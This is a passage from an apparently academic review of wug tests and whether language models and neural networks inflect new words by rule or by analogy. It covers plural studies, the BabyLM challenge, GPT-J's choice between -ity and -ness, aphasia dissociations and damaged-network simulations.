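| Predicted from number of speakers | English, Spanish, Greek, Catalan |
| Observed | Spanish, English, Greek, Catalan |

The predicted rankings differ only in the order of Catalan and Greek, and the models' advantage in Greek over Catalan was not significant (p = 0.07). Also, some of the Catalan errors were spelling mistakes. The plural of *fronja* is *fronges*, because Catalan writes *g* instead of *j* before *e*. Both speakers and models often wrote *fronjes*, which has the right ending but keeps the *j*.

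A statistical comparison favoured the number of speakers by 12.8 points of AIC, the criterion from the 2021 competition. This difference is not decisive, because the models' roughly 600 answers come from only four languages and are not separate pieces of evidence about languages. Pantelidou and colleagues then fitted an equation with both factors and their interaction, and inferred that greater complexity helps when two languages have similar numbers of speakers. With its constant, this equation has four adjustable numbers and can reproduce any four average scores, so its good fit adds no evidence.

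The number of speakers also only roughly indicates how much text a language has. Pantelidou and colleagues point out that Basque has about 800,000 speakers and Swahili about 150 million, yet Basque has six times as many Wikipedia articles. Their complexity score covers a language's whole grammar, including verbs, although they tested only plurals.

Dang and colleagues attribute differences between languages to complexity, while Pantelidou and colleagues attribute them mainly to data. Each study covers too few languages to settle the matter. A better test would compare many languages, measuring the amount of training text for each and how predictable the particular inflection is.

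### One expected form or the range of answers

Like the earlier networks, a language model can be highly accurate and still match speakers poorly. Suppose 60% of speakers say *veeded*, 25% say *ved* and 15% say *vode*. The table compares three imaginary models with these speakers. The last column shows the share of a model's answers that would have to change to match the speakers' percentages.

| Model's answers | Correct at k = 1 (%) | Correct at k = 3 (%) | Linear correlation with speakers | Answers that would have to change (%) |
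|---|---|---|---|---|
| always *veeded* | 100 | 100 | 0.98 | 40 |
| the same percentages as speakers | 60 | 100 | 1.00 | 0 |
| always *vode* | 0 | 100 | −0.67 | 85 |

The first model is the most accurate at k = 1, but only the second behaves like speakers. All three appear perfect at k = 3. The correlation shows that the third model is a poor match but hardly separates the first two.

Scoring against a single expected form is reasonable where speakers agree on that form. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) relies on this in Turkish. It invents each root by keeping the last vowel and last consonant of a real root and changing the other letters. Turkish endings depend on those two sounds, so the invented root takes the same endings as the real one. On one task with invented roots, agreement between human annotators was 0.91 in Turkish and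 0.78 in Finnish, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

In wug tests, German plurals and English verbs that resemble *sing* have no single correct answer, so researchers need either many answers from the model or its probabilities. Weissweiler and colleagues compared ChatGPT's German endings with speakers' most common ones and found that it overused -s and -en, but they did not measure whether its answers varied on the same nouns as speakers' answers. They noticed that ChatGPT tended to give either a top choice among speakers or an implausible form, while the trained programs more often gave a form that only some speakers preferred. On this evidence, ChatGPT in 2023 matched the range of speakers' answers less well than its scores at k = 1 suggest.

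### Small models in the BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on no more text than a person might encounter while growing up. The main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one 10 million. The 2025 edition included two wug tasks (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). One used the English verbs from the ChatGPT study, and the other used invented adjectives. The organizers announced the verb task only two weeks before the deadline so that entrants could not tailor their models to it.

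The score is the correlation between the probability that a model gives each possible form and the share of speakers who preferred that form. It takes account of the range of human answers and does not require the model to follow instructions, which models of this size do poorly. The organizers can also check their standard training text for test items, which no one outside OpenAI can do for ChatGPT's training text.

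Scores on the past tense did not change over roughly the first 10 to 50 million words of training, then began to rise more steadily. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the models may have moved from memorizing or overgeneralizing to true generalization. But the regular form was always the most common human answer, so a model could also raise its correlation just by learning to prefer *-ed* equally for every verb. Separate correlations for regular and irregular forms, as in the earlier English studies, would show whether the models had learned more than this preference.

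Results also varied between models. One entry improved on the wug tasks by hiding the hardest-to-predict pieces of text more often during training, which gave the model more practice at filling them in. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports near-zero or negative correlations on both wug tasks for every version of a model trained on dialogue.

The challenge compares the answers of models trained on a child's amount of text with those of 28 volunteers. Children's answers would be hard to use instead. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) points out that children reliably answer wug tests correctly only from about first grade, though they learn the English plural rule by the age of two. A two-year-old who fails the test may therefore know the rule, and a small model's low score does not show that the model is behind a child of that age.

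The call for the 2026 BabyLM challenge, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. The official tasks for the two English tracks, listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), no longer include a wug test.

### Models that remain untested

Most of the evidence on prompted models comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The most recent additions are Grok 3 and DeepSeek, which Pantelidou and colleagues tested in 2025. None of the three studies that prompted models included a Claude or Gemini model. There appears to be no published wug test of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, so the errors found in 2023 may no longer occur.

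Repeating the plural test on these models would reveal little, because several older models already got every Spanish noun right. The existing word lists are also public and may be in newer models' training data. A more informative test would use new words that speakers inflect differently, and collect enough answers from the model for each word to compare their range with that of the speakers' answers.

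## Whether language models extend patterns by rule or by analogy

A language model that gives *wugs* as the plural of *wug* may be applying a rule, or it may be relying on similar words such as *bug* and *mug*. Both methods give the same answer, so a correct plural doesn't show which one the model used. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests endings for which the two methods can give different answers. These endings, such as *-ity* in *availability* and *-ness* in *selfishness*, turn adjectives into nouns.

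### Why *-ity* and *-ness*

These endings belong to derivation, which forms new words instead of inflecting existing ones. The choice between them depends largely on how the adjective ends. The table shows how many different nouns of each kind occur in the Pile, a large public collection of text.

| Adjective ending | Real example | Invented adjective | Nouns in *-ity* | Nouns in *-ness* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
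| -able | available, availability | tegornable | 11,081 | 1,034 |
| -ish | selfish, selfishness | friquish | 0 | 1,502 |
| -ive | sensitive, sensitivity | cormasive | 4,508 | 2,438 |
| -ous | luminous, luminosity | momogorous | 1,372 | 2,450 |

A rule that adds *-ness* to adjectives in *-ish* turns the made-up adjective *friquish* into *friquishness*. Analogy gives the same result, because every known adjective in *-ish* takes *-ness*. With adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous*, both *-ness* and *-ity* are common. A rule learner has to find narrower contexts that favour one of them, while an exemplar model uses the ending found on the known adjectives most similar to the new one.

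### The design

Hofmann and colleagues tested GPT-J, a 2021 language model with about six billion weights, because its training text, the Pile, is public. They could therefore check that the invented adjectives and the nouns formed from them never occurred there, and train simpler models on adjectives and nouns from the same text.

The researchers used a program to generate 50 made-up adjectives for each of the four endings by imitating the letter sequences of real ones. For each adjective, they compared the probabilities that GPT-J assigned to the two possible nouns, such as *cormasivity* and *cormasiveness*, and counted the more probable one as the model's answer. They did this with 12 prompts, some of which asked for a noun while others contained little more than the adjective, and averaged the results.

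The simpler models were the rule learner (the minimal generalization learner) and the exemplar model (the generalized context model) described earlier. Each had one version that counted every known noun once (types) and another that counted every occurrence (tokens).

For the invented adjective *pepulative*, both versions of the rule learner chose *-ity*, because their most reliable rule for this word adds *-ity* after *-tive*. Most known adjectives in *-lative* also take *-ity*, with 88 nouns in *-ity* and 27 in *-ness*. But *manipulative*, which is especially similar to *pepulative*, usually takes *-ness*. The Pile contains *manipulativeness* 1,544 times and *manipulativity* only 26 times.

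Suppose *manipulative* has a similarity of 0.5 to *pepulative*, and four other adjectives have a similarity of 0.2 each. Suppose also that these four form nouns only in *-ity*, and that each noun occurs 100 times. With these invented similarities, the exemplar model would calculate the following support.

| Counting | Support for *-ity* | Support for *-ness* | Share for *-ness* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
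| types | 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.3 | 0.5 | 28 |
| tokens | 0.5 × 26 + 4 × 0.2 × 100 = 93 | 0.5 × 1,544 = 772 | 89 |

In the actual experiment, the exemplar model likewise chose *-ity* when it counted types and *-ness* when it counted tokens. GPT-J chose *-ness*.

### Which model matched GPT-J

The next table shows the percentage of invented adjectives for which each model chose the same noun as GPT-J.

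| Adjective ending | Rule learner, types | Rule learner, tokens | Exemplar model, types | Exemplar model, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

All four models always chose *-ity* after *-able* and *-ness* after *-ish*, so adjectives with these endings cannot distinguish the models. Where the choice of suffix varied, the token-based exemplar model matched GPT-J best. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J cannot be forming all its nouns by rule.

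The exemplar model's lead is too small to support such a strong conclusion. For *-ive*, it beat the token-based rule learner by 2.6 percentage points, or about one word in 50, which was not statistically significant. For *-ous*, its lead over the better rule learner was significant but was only about two words. The exemplar model was also ahead only when it used token counts. Its type-based version did worse than the type-based rule learner on both classes.

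Even the best model disagreed with GPT-J on about 30% of these adjectives, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The results therefore favour token-based analogy over only one rule learner, which uses just the best rule for each form. A learner that combined several rules might match GPT-J equally well.

### Nouns that GPT-J had seen

Analogy requires remembered examples, so Hofmann and colleagues also tested GPT-J on 48,995 real adjectives with ten different endings. For 89.5% of the adjectives, GPT-J preferred the noun that was more frequent in the Pile.

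Much of this success requires no memory of individual nouns. For adjectives in *-able*, *-al*, *-ar* and *-ic*, GPT-J's accuracy was between 87% and 90%. The published counts imply that always answering *-ity* would have been slightly more accurate in each of these classes. The evidence for stored nouns comes from *-ive* and *-ous*, where GPT-J reached 84% and 79%. Always choosing the more common ending would probably have been right for only about two-thirds of those adjectives.

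The researchers then examined adjectives with only one of the two nouns in the Pile. They defined GPT-J's confidence as

log p(noun in the Pile) − log p(the other noun).

Hofmann and colleagues measured GPT-J's confidence in a noun by comparing it with the form that takes the other suffix, such as *selfishness* with *selfishity*. For every adjective ending and every prompt, GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred over 100 times than about those that occurred at most ten times. Hofmann and colleagues argued that frequency should not matter if a rule builds these nouns, because a rule-based system would not store them. They concluded that GPT-J has no rule for any of the ten adjective endings.

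But a model could store *selfishness* and still use a rule for *friquish*. Hofmann and colleagues note in the version published in 2025 that a model might memorize examples yet generalize only by rule. The frequency effect doesn't exclude this, because training to predict text makes frequent words more probable whether or not the model also has a rule. Nor do the invented adjectives in *-able* and *-ish*, since the rule learner and the exemplar model gave identical answers for them. The frequency effect does count against a strict dual-route account of GPT-J, in which the model stores only irregular forms.

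Hofmann and colleagues also found that frequency mattered more in classes where the two endings compete. They measured competition by entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of adjectives that favour *-ity*. Entropy is 0 when all adjectives take the same ending and 1 when they are evenly split. The noun counts above give 0 for *-ish*, about 0.42 for *-able* and 0.93 for *-ive*. Across classes, entropy accounted for 75% of the variation in how much frequency raised GPT-J's confidence. Hofmann and colleagues took this as a sign of analogy, because memory of a particular noun should matter more when similar words disagree.

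However, they measured the rise as a percentage of the confidence for rare nouns, which could produce this pattern by itself. If frequency added one unit of confidence in every class, a rise from 1 to 2 in a varying class would count as 100%, but a rise from 4 to 5 in a regular class would count as 25%. Comparing the absolute increases would show how much of the effect remains.

### Speakers and GPT-4

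To compare the models with people, Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the two nouns. Each speaker judged half of the adjectives, so every adjective received 11 answers. The table shows the percentage of adjectives on which each model agreed with the majority.

| Adjective ending | Rule learner, types | Rule learner, tokens | Exemplar model, types | Exemplar model, tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
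|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.3 | 96 |
| -ish | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| -ive | 72 | 68 | 76 | 70 | 63.2 | 44 |
| -ous | 56 | 52 | 64 | 52 | 50.3 | 40 |

The type-based exemplar model matched speakers best, and both language models did worse on every class except *-ish*, where GPT-4 tied with it. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to people generalizing from types and language models from tokens. Consistent with this, Corkery and colleagues found that their English past-tense networks matched speakers less well when trained on verbs in proportion to how often they are used.

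The evidence that people rely on types is fairly consistent, since the type-based version of each simple model matched people better on both varying classes. The evidence that GPT-J relies on tokens is less consistent. Counting tokens improved the exemplar model's match to GPT-J, but it worsened the rule learner's match for *-ous* and hardly changed it for *-ive*.

The speakers' majority choice is also an unreliable standard for these classes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between speakers was only 0.096 for *-ive* and 0.054 for *-ous*. If 60% of all English speakers would choose *-ity* for a certain adjective, a random group of 11 would have a majority for *-ity* only about 75% of the time. A model that correctly predicted the whole population's preference would therefore seem wrong about 25% of the time.

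GPT-4 matched the majority on 42 of the 100 adjectives in the varying classes, which is not reliably different from chance. Hofmann and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 relies on token frequency even more than GPT-J does. But they had no access to GPT-4's probabilities and instead asked it to choose a noun, so the change of method could explain some of the difference. The simple models had also learned from GPT-J's training text, not GPT-4's. The token-based versions of these models matched GPT-4 better than the type-based versions, but for *-ive* even the best of them matched it only half the time.

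A separate test compared people's familiarity ratings for 2,835 rare real words with the probabilities GPT-J gave those words. Words with recognizable parts, such as *precancellation*, were more familiar to people than words without them but received lower probabilities from GPT-J on average. Hofmann and colleagues inferred that GPT-J lacks a vocabulary organized by types. Word length may explain part of the result, because words with prefixes and suffixes may consist of more tokens, which tends to lower their probability.

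### Other evidence on abstraction

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that generalization in natural language does not require algebraic rules, citing Hofmann and colleagues. Later experiments have tested for abstraction in other parts of language.

*Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) tracked which words the language model GPT-2 small predicted after different verbs during training. Verbs of different classes, such as *give* and *go*, became distinguishable about 50 training steps before verbs within a class, such as *give* and *sell*, began to differ. An exemplar account predicts that knowledge of individual verbs comes first, so Jian and Manning concluded that abstraction drives the model's learning.

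Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a learner with no abstraction can produce the same order. Their simplest learner treats every verb separately. It begins by giving all possible next words the same probability, then moves smoothly towards the verb's true probabilities:

estimate = (1 − α) × equal probabilities + α × true probabilities,

where α rises from 0 to 1. In 5,400 simulated runs, differences between classes appeared first 85% of the time, although the learner had no representation of classes.

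The way Jian and Manning detected the two kinds of difference explains this. Their test for classes only requires verbs to be further from verbs in the other class than from verbs in their own. Their test for individual verbs requires an average distance above 0.01 within a class. If the distances are 0.003 between classes and 0.001 within them, the first test can succeed while the second fails. The order of learning is therefore weak evidence for abstraction. Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether a network's knowledge of a class can be separated from its knowledge of individual words, since the same weights encode both.

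Two newer studies compare how people and language models extend sentence patterns. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports that people consistently used the relation between active and passive sentences to generalize, while models did worse on passive sentences than on active ones. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models can interpret new combinations of words but do not avoid combinations that speakers avoid. Neither study compares a rule learner with an exemplar model.

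The best evidence for something closer to a rule comes from the choice between *a* and *an*. The invented tokens in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* had little overall resemblance to real words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest real token was 0.17 to 0.24, compared with about 0.7 for real words. Yet changing the relevant sound feature switched most of them from *a* to *an*. An exemplar model that relied on overall similarity to stored words would have had little basis for this choice, but one that compared words only on that feature could still produce it.

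### From new words to inflection

The regular English past tense resembles the *-ish* class because one pattern covers nearly all verbs, so Hofmann and colleagues' results do not show whether a language model forms *blafed* by rule or by analogy. Their varying classes are more like English verbs in *-ing* or German plurals, where several patterns compete.

Derivation is also less strict than inflection about one form excluding another. The published counts imply that about 3,500 of the adjectives, or 7%, have nouns in both *-ity* and *-ness*, whereas most English verbs have only one accepted past tense. A model may therefore learn that *sensitivity* and *sensitiveness* compete more than *went* and *goed* do. However, *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity* (2025) groups derivation with inflection, arguing that restrictions on both make generalization possible.

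If language models generalize from tokens, they should give invented English verbs irregular forms too often, because English has few irregular verbs but uses them very often. ChatGPT's frequent failure to add *-ed* in the 2023 wug test fits this prediction, but so does its tendency to substitute real words.

No one appears to have replied directly to Hofmann and colleagues, replicated their work, or extended their method to inflection. German plurals would be a good test case because nouns with no plural ending make up a much larger share of tokens than of types, so a model trained on types and one trained on tokens should give different answers for some invented nouns. Researchers would need a language model with public training text, and enough speakers per noun to estimate how often people choose each ending.

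## What error patterns show about the mechanism

The dual-route account predicts that regular and irregular forms can fail separately. Its supporters also argue that if the two kinds of form fail separately, or respond differently to a word's frequency and its similarity to other words, then two mechanisms must produce them. That argument works only if a single mechanism could not produce the same pattern of errors.

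### Two patients with opposite difficulties

The best-known evidence comes from Ullman, Corkin and colleagues (1997), in *A Neural Dissociation Within Language*. They asked patients with brain damage or disease for the past tenses of regular verbs (*looked*), invented verbs (*plagged*) and irregular verbs (*dug*). Two of the patients, FCL and JLU, had aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain injury. FCL's speech was non-fluent and JLU's was fluent. Krauska and Feldman (2022) report both patients' scores in *Modeling the regular/irregular dissociation in non-fluent aphasia in a recurrent neural network*.

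| Patient | Damaged area | Regular verbs correct (%) | Irregular verbs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCL | front of the left hemisphere | 20 | 69 |
| JLU | left temporal and parietal lobes | 90 | 63 |

Psychologists call this a double dissociation. JLU's scores alone would be weak evidence, because irregular verbs might be harder and so be more affected by any damage. FCL's scores rule out that explanation. FCL also did not add *-ed* to irregular verbs, which is what one would expect if FCL had lost the rule.

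However, the two patients scored almost the same on irregular verbs and differed almost entirely on regular verbs. The case for a damaged memory route in JLU therefore depends on comparing JLU's own scores on regular and irregular verbs.

Ullman and colleagues found similar patterns in groups of patients. People with Alzheimer's disease, which impairs memory for facts and words, made more errors on irregular verbs. People with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement and learned procedures, made more errors on regular and invented verbs, though the difference was much smaller than FCL's. People with Huntington's disease, which causes excess movement, overused the regular ending. The dual-route account explains all three results if the rule depends on the same brain system as learned movements.

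### Other patients

FCL may be unusual. Krauska and Feldman describe a 2007 analysis by Yasmeen Faroqi-Shah of 66 people with non-fluent aphasia, who spoke seven languages. Many German and Dutch speakers and some English speakers did well on regular verbs and had varying trouble with irregular ones. If this kind of aphasia damaged a rule and spared memory, most of the 66 should have done well on irregular verbs and worse on regular ones.

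The line that best fits the 66 patients is

irregular score = 0.53 × regular score + 20.

The regression line predicts that a patient who gets 20% of regular verbs right, as FCL did, will get about 31% of irregular verbs right. FCL got 69%. The line also predicts that patients with very low regular scores will do better on irregular verbs, but this does not require a separate memory. When two scores are only loosely related, people chosen for an extreme score on one will usually be less extreme on the other.

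*Broca's area and inflectional morphology* (2006) reports on German speakers whose aphasia resembled FCL's. None had a selective problem with regular verbs, and most had one with irregular verbs. Damage spread throughout a neural network gave a similar result. Since general damage can produce JLU's problem with irregular verbs, FCL's problem with regular verbs is the one that needs explaining.

### Damage to sounds and damage to meanings

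In *Impairments in verb morphology after brain injury*, Joanisse and Seidenberg (1999) proposed that the two kinds of patient have lost different kinds of information. Their network connects the sounds of verbs with their meanings. It relies heavily on meaning to produce an irregular past tense, because the sound of *take* does not predict *took* and the network has to identify the word. An invented verb has no meaning, so the network can inflect it only by its sound.

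In an example with invented numbers, sounds give the regular ending a support of 3, and the meaning of *take* gives *took* a support of 5. The network produces the form with the most support, if that support is at least 2.

| Damage | Invented verb *wug* | Real verb *take* |
|---|---|---|
| none | *wugged* 3: correct | *took* 5, *taked* 3: correct |
| meaning loses half its support | *wugged* 3: correct | *took* 2.5, *taked* 3: overregularization |
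| sounds lose two-thirds of their support | *wugged* 1: no answer | *took* 5, *taked* 1: correct |

The example has two parts, sounds and meanings, that can fail separately, but neither is reserved for one class of verb because both contribute to every real verb. In a later review, Joanisse describes the theory as one type of processing spread across several brain regions. That could explain why the location of the damage matters without assuming a region that handles rules.

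A known regular verb such as *look* should get some support from its meaning. On this account, damage to sound processing should affect the invented form *plagged* more than *looked*. If a rule supplies both endings, both forms should be affected equally, unless speakers also store common forms like *looked*.

Evidence from patients complicates this account. If irregular verbs depend on meaning, people who lose word meanings should lose irregular past tenses too. This often happens, but *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense* describes patients with damaged meanings and no special trouble with irregular verbs, and others with intact meanings who do have special trouble with them. It suggests that the two deficits often occur together because neighbouring brain areas store both kinds of information. A word's sound predicts neither its meaning nor an irregular past tense, so the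 brain has to learn both word by word.

The other difficulty concerns regular verbs. McClelland and Patterson attributed some patients' problems with these verbs to endings that are hard to hear and pronounce, such as the two consonants at the end of *walked*. But *The processing of English regular inflections* found that a final *t* or *d* made words harder to process only when the word ended like a regularly inflected form. Difficult sounds alone do not explain that result, although a network could learn the statistical pattern that marks such endings.

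Regular and irregular verbs can also be impaired separately while a network is still learning. *Commentary on Thomas* describes two deficits that have opposite effects on a single network learning both kinds of verb. Removing many connections makes it harder for the network to respond to particular combinations of sounds, which it needs to do for exceptions. The other deficit mainly affects regular verbs. This is relevant to developmental disorders because some researchers have reported that children with Williams syndrome do relatively well on regular forms, while children with specific language impairment do relatively well on irregular ones.

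### Random damage to one network

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) trained a network that learned the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. The network does not represent meanings or separate different kinds of information. They then made 1,065 damaged copies of the trained network, removing a random 3% of the connections from each.

Juola and Plunkett damaged every copy of the network equally severely, but the results varied. They expressed each copy's score on each class of word as a percentage of its score before the damage. Most copies lost a moderate amount, and a few lost very little or very much. The scores for different classes were only partly related, so some copies did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, while others did the opposite.

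Double dissociations are easy to find when researchers select the most striking cases. Suppose that, across patients, the difference between irregular and regular scores follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Among 1,000 patients, about 23 would score at least 30 points higher on irregular verbs, and about another 23 would score at least 30 points higher on regular verbs. A journal that reported only these patients would contain many double dissociations.

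Some of the apparent independence between classes is noise from small word sets. The undamaged network got only 20 of 26 irregular nouns right, so losing one of them lowered its relative score on that class by five percentage points, while losing one regular verb among hundreds made hardly any difference.

The network did least well on the comparison between irregular and regular verbs, which matters most for FCL. Juola and Plunkett found few extreme cases in which the network kept its irregular verbs and lost its regular ones. It sometimes did better on irregular verbs, but a pattern as strong as FCL's seems to have been rare or absent.

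Chance also cannot explain group differences. If the location of the damage had no effect, patients with Alzheimer's disease and patients with Parkinson's disease should not show opposite patterns on average. Juola and Plunkett's argument is strong against conclusions drawn from one or two selected patients, but the group differences in Ullman and colleagues' study require either an explanation like Joanisse and Seidenberg's or one with two routes.

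### Damage to an encoder-decoder

Krauska and Feldman repeated the experiment with the kind of encoder-decoder that Kirov and Cotterell had used. They trained it on three versions of the same verb list and then set between 5% and 100% of its connection weights to zero. They tested it on 80 regular and 80 irregular verbs from its training data.

| Training data | Irregular share of training examples (%) | Verbs that survived damage better |
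|---|---|---|
| each verb once | under 5 | regular |
| verbs in proportion to their use | 26 | mostly regular |
| mostly irregular verbs | 95 | irregular, at nearly every level of damage |

In a second simulation, the network was trained most on the examples it predicted least accurately. When verbs appeared in proportion to their use, it did about equally well on both kinds. This result is closer to that of the average English speaker in the 2007 analysis but still far from FCL's.

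Krauska and Feldman concluded that a single mechanism can produce the dissociation. Their results show that a damaged network with no separate memory can still inflect irregular verbs better than regular ones, but only when regular verbs make up 5% of the training examples. FCL and JLU both learned English, so a network has to produce both patterns after the same training, but Krauska and Feldman's network needed different training data for each.

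Even a reliable double dissociation would not show how much of the system is separate. Chater points out in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that two tasks can fail separately even if their mechanisms overlap almost completely. Suppose inflection uses ten components: eight for all verbs, one only for regular verbs and one only for irregular verbs. Damage to either of the last two would impair one class and spare the other. This pattern would be evidence of some difference in how the two classes are processed, but not of two entirely separate routes.

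### Odd-sounding words

Researchers can also look for a rule-like component in healthy speakers' answers. Such a component should add the regular ending to *ploamph* as readily as to *plip*, and Prasada and Pinker found that people roughly do this.

In English, a system based on similarity could do it too. Suppose an exemplar model knows Kirov and Cotterell's 4,039 verbs, and an invented verb is equally far from all of them. Every stored verb then has the same similarity, s, and the regular ending's share is

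3,871s / (3,871s + 168s) = 0.96.

The value of s cancels out, so the model chooses the regular ending however strange the verb is, but total similarity still falls with distance. If people's ratings depend on total similarity, odd-sounding verbs should get lower ratings. If the ratings depend only on the regular ending's share of that total, they can stay the same.

This test can separate the accounts only if the regular ending is in the minority. German -s is a minority ending, but speakers used it on only 6.4% of Non-Rhymes. Frequent use of -s on these words would have been hard to explain without a rule.

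Past-tense forms such as *flied out* are a stronger test, because similarity in sound predicts *flew out*. A similarity-based system could produce *flied out* only if it also compared words by meaning or by whether they come from nouns, and learned that this information outweighs a perfect match in sound.

### Frequency

If a rule builds regular past tenses, the frequency of a particular regular form should not matter. Juola and Plunkett cite a 1992 study by Kim Daugherty and Mark Seidenberg in which frequency affected reading aloud much more for irregular forms than for regular ones.

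A single network can produce the same difference, because learning one regular verb also improves its performance on similar regular verbs. Suppose each use of a verb adds 1 to the support for its past tense, and that a regular verb gets another 100 from similar regular verbs. Let the chance of a correct answer be support/(support + 10).

| Verb | Uses | Support from similar verbs | Chance of a correct answer |
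|---|---|---|---|
| common regular | 200 | 100 | 0.97 |
| rare regular | 2 | 100 | 0.91 |
| common irregular | 200 | 0 | 0.95 |
| rare irregular | 2 | 0 | 0.17 |

Frequency changes the result by 6 percentage points for regular verbs and 79 for irregular ones. An experiment with few participants could easily miss the smaller effect, making regular verbs appear unaffected by frequency. An exemplar model that counts each verb once would show no effect of token frequency, even for irregular verbs.

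The opposite result, a frequency effect like GPT-J's, is no more decisive. It can show that a system stores a form, but not how the system produces forms it has not stored.

### Blends

In the dual-route account, retrieving *slung* blocks the regular *-ed* rule, so blends like *slunged* should be rare. Blocking is only one way to avoid blends, though, because they depend on whether the system chooses the vowel and the ending together.

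If a network changed the vowel of *sling* 55% of the time and independently added the regular ending 45% of the time, about a quarter of its answers would be blends such as *slunged* (0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25). The 1986 network was vulnerable to this error. An encoder-decoder does not make the two choices independently, so it gave *slunged* a probability of only 1.5% in the earlier example. An exemplar model that picks one class and then builds the form cannot produce a blend.

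The absence of blends is good evidence against a system that selects each part of an inflection pattern independently. It does not show whether the system uses a rule or similarity, because either could produce one complete pattern at a time.

### Representations inside the networks

Many mechanisms can produce the same errors, so some researchers examine a model's internal states directly. Corkery and colleagues found that their network's encoder grouped verbs by their final sounds. This might have happened only because the encoder reads those sounds last, so they trained another network on verbs with the sounds in reverse order. It still grouped verbs by their original endings, which now came first. The network had apparently learned that a verb's ending matters for its past tense.

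When Corkery and colleagues plotted the decoder's states for individual sounds, the sounds formed three groups, corresponding to the endings /t/, /d/ and /ɪd/. The one exception was *h*, which appeared among the voiced sounds, but no English word ends in *h*. The network had received each sound as an arbitrary symbol, so it must have learned these groups from the verbs. But a plot cannot show whether the network uses the groups to choose an ending.

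*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tested whether small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families represent phonological information about words and use it to choose between *a* and *an*. The researchers trained a classifier on words whose spelling matches their first sound, such as *banana* and *apple*, and then tested it on exceptions such as *hour* and *university*. Across the three models, it classified 129 of 132 exceptions correctly. The information lay along one direction in the models' representations of words, and after the researchers removed that direction, a new classifier did no better than chance on ordinary words.

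Changing an invented token along the same direction shifted the choice of article, as described earlier. But when a model writes a sentence, it has to choose the article before writing the next word. In these experiments, the model's state at this point already contained a prediction of that word. Changing the prediction along the corresponding direction reversed at most between 84% and 90% of article choices, depending on the model. Invented tokens also shifted similar choices in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French.

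One feature largely determines the choice between *a* and *an*, whatever the rest of the word is like, which is close to a rule-like component. The choice is still graded, and the models preferred *a* more strongly than *an*, probably because *a* is more common. The researchers use "rule-like" only for the models' behaviour and do not claim to have found a symbolic rule. The direction also had little consistent effect when they asked the models whether an invented word began with a vowel sound, so a model's answers to questions about sounds may not reveal what it uses when it writes.

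### Choosing a class and choosing a sound

Neither finding shows how a model decides that a verb is regular. To produce a regular past tense, a model has to choose the regular pattern and then give the ending the right sound, and it can get one right and the other wrong.

| Past tense of *spling* | Pattern | Sound of the ending |
|---|---|---|
| *splinged*, ending in /d/ | regular | correct |
| *splinged*, ending in /t/ | regular | wrong |
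| *splung* | irregular | no ending |

Corkery and colleagues note that a 1999 network by Plunkett and Juola often gave invented verbs a regular ending with the wrong voicing. Their own network had learned the voicing pattern but still gave *stup* as the past tense of *stip*.

The choice between *a* and *an* resembles the choice of /t/, /d/ or /ɪd/ for the regular past-tense ending. Both depend on a neighbouring sound and have almost no exceptions that a speaker must memorize. The choice between *splinged* and *splung* is different, because no single sound separates regular from irregular verbs. For example, *trim* and *swim* rhyme, but their past tenses are *trimmed* and *swam*. Evidence of a rule for how the regular ending sounds therefore does not imply a default rule for choosing the regular pattern.

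The encoder's groups also do not show how the model chooses an inflection pattern. A similarity-based system has to represent which verbs end alike, but so does the memory route in the dual-route account, in order to extend *cling/clung* to *spling*.

Damaging a network could provide better evidence, because researchers can repeat the damage on identical copies. They could disable the units that are especially active for regular verbs and compare the result with disabling random groups of the same size. They would have to match the regular and irregular test verbs in frequency, since irregular verbs tend to be more common. If the selected units implement a default rule, disabling them should remove the regular endings of *walk*, *blafe* and *ploamph* together and leave *sang* and *went* intact. Random damage should almost never produce so large a difference. If the network instead depends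 on similarity to known verbs, *ploamph* should lose its ending with less damage than *blafe*.
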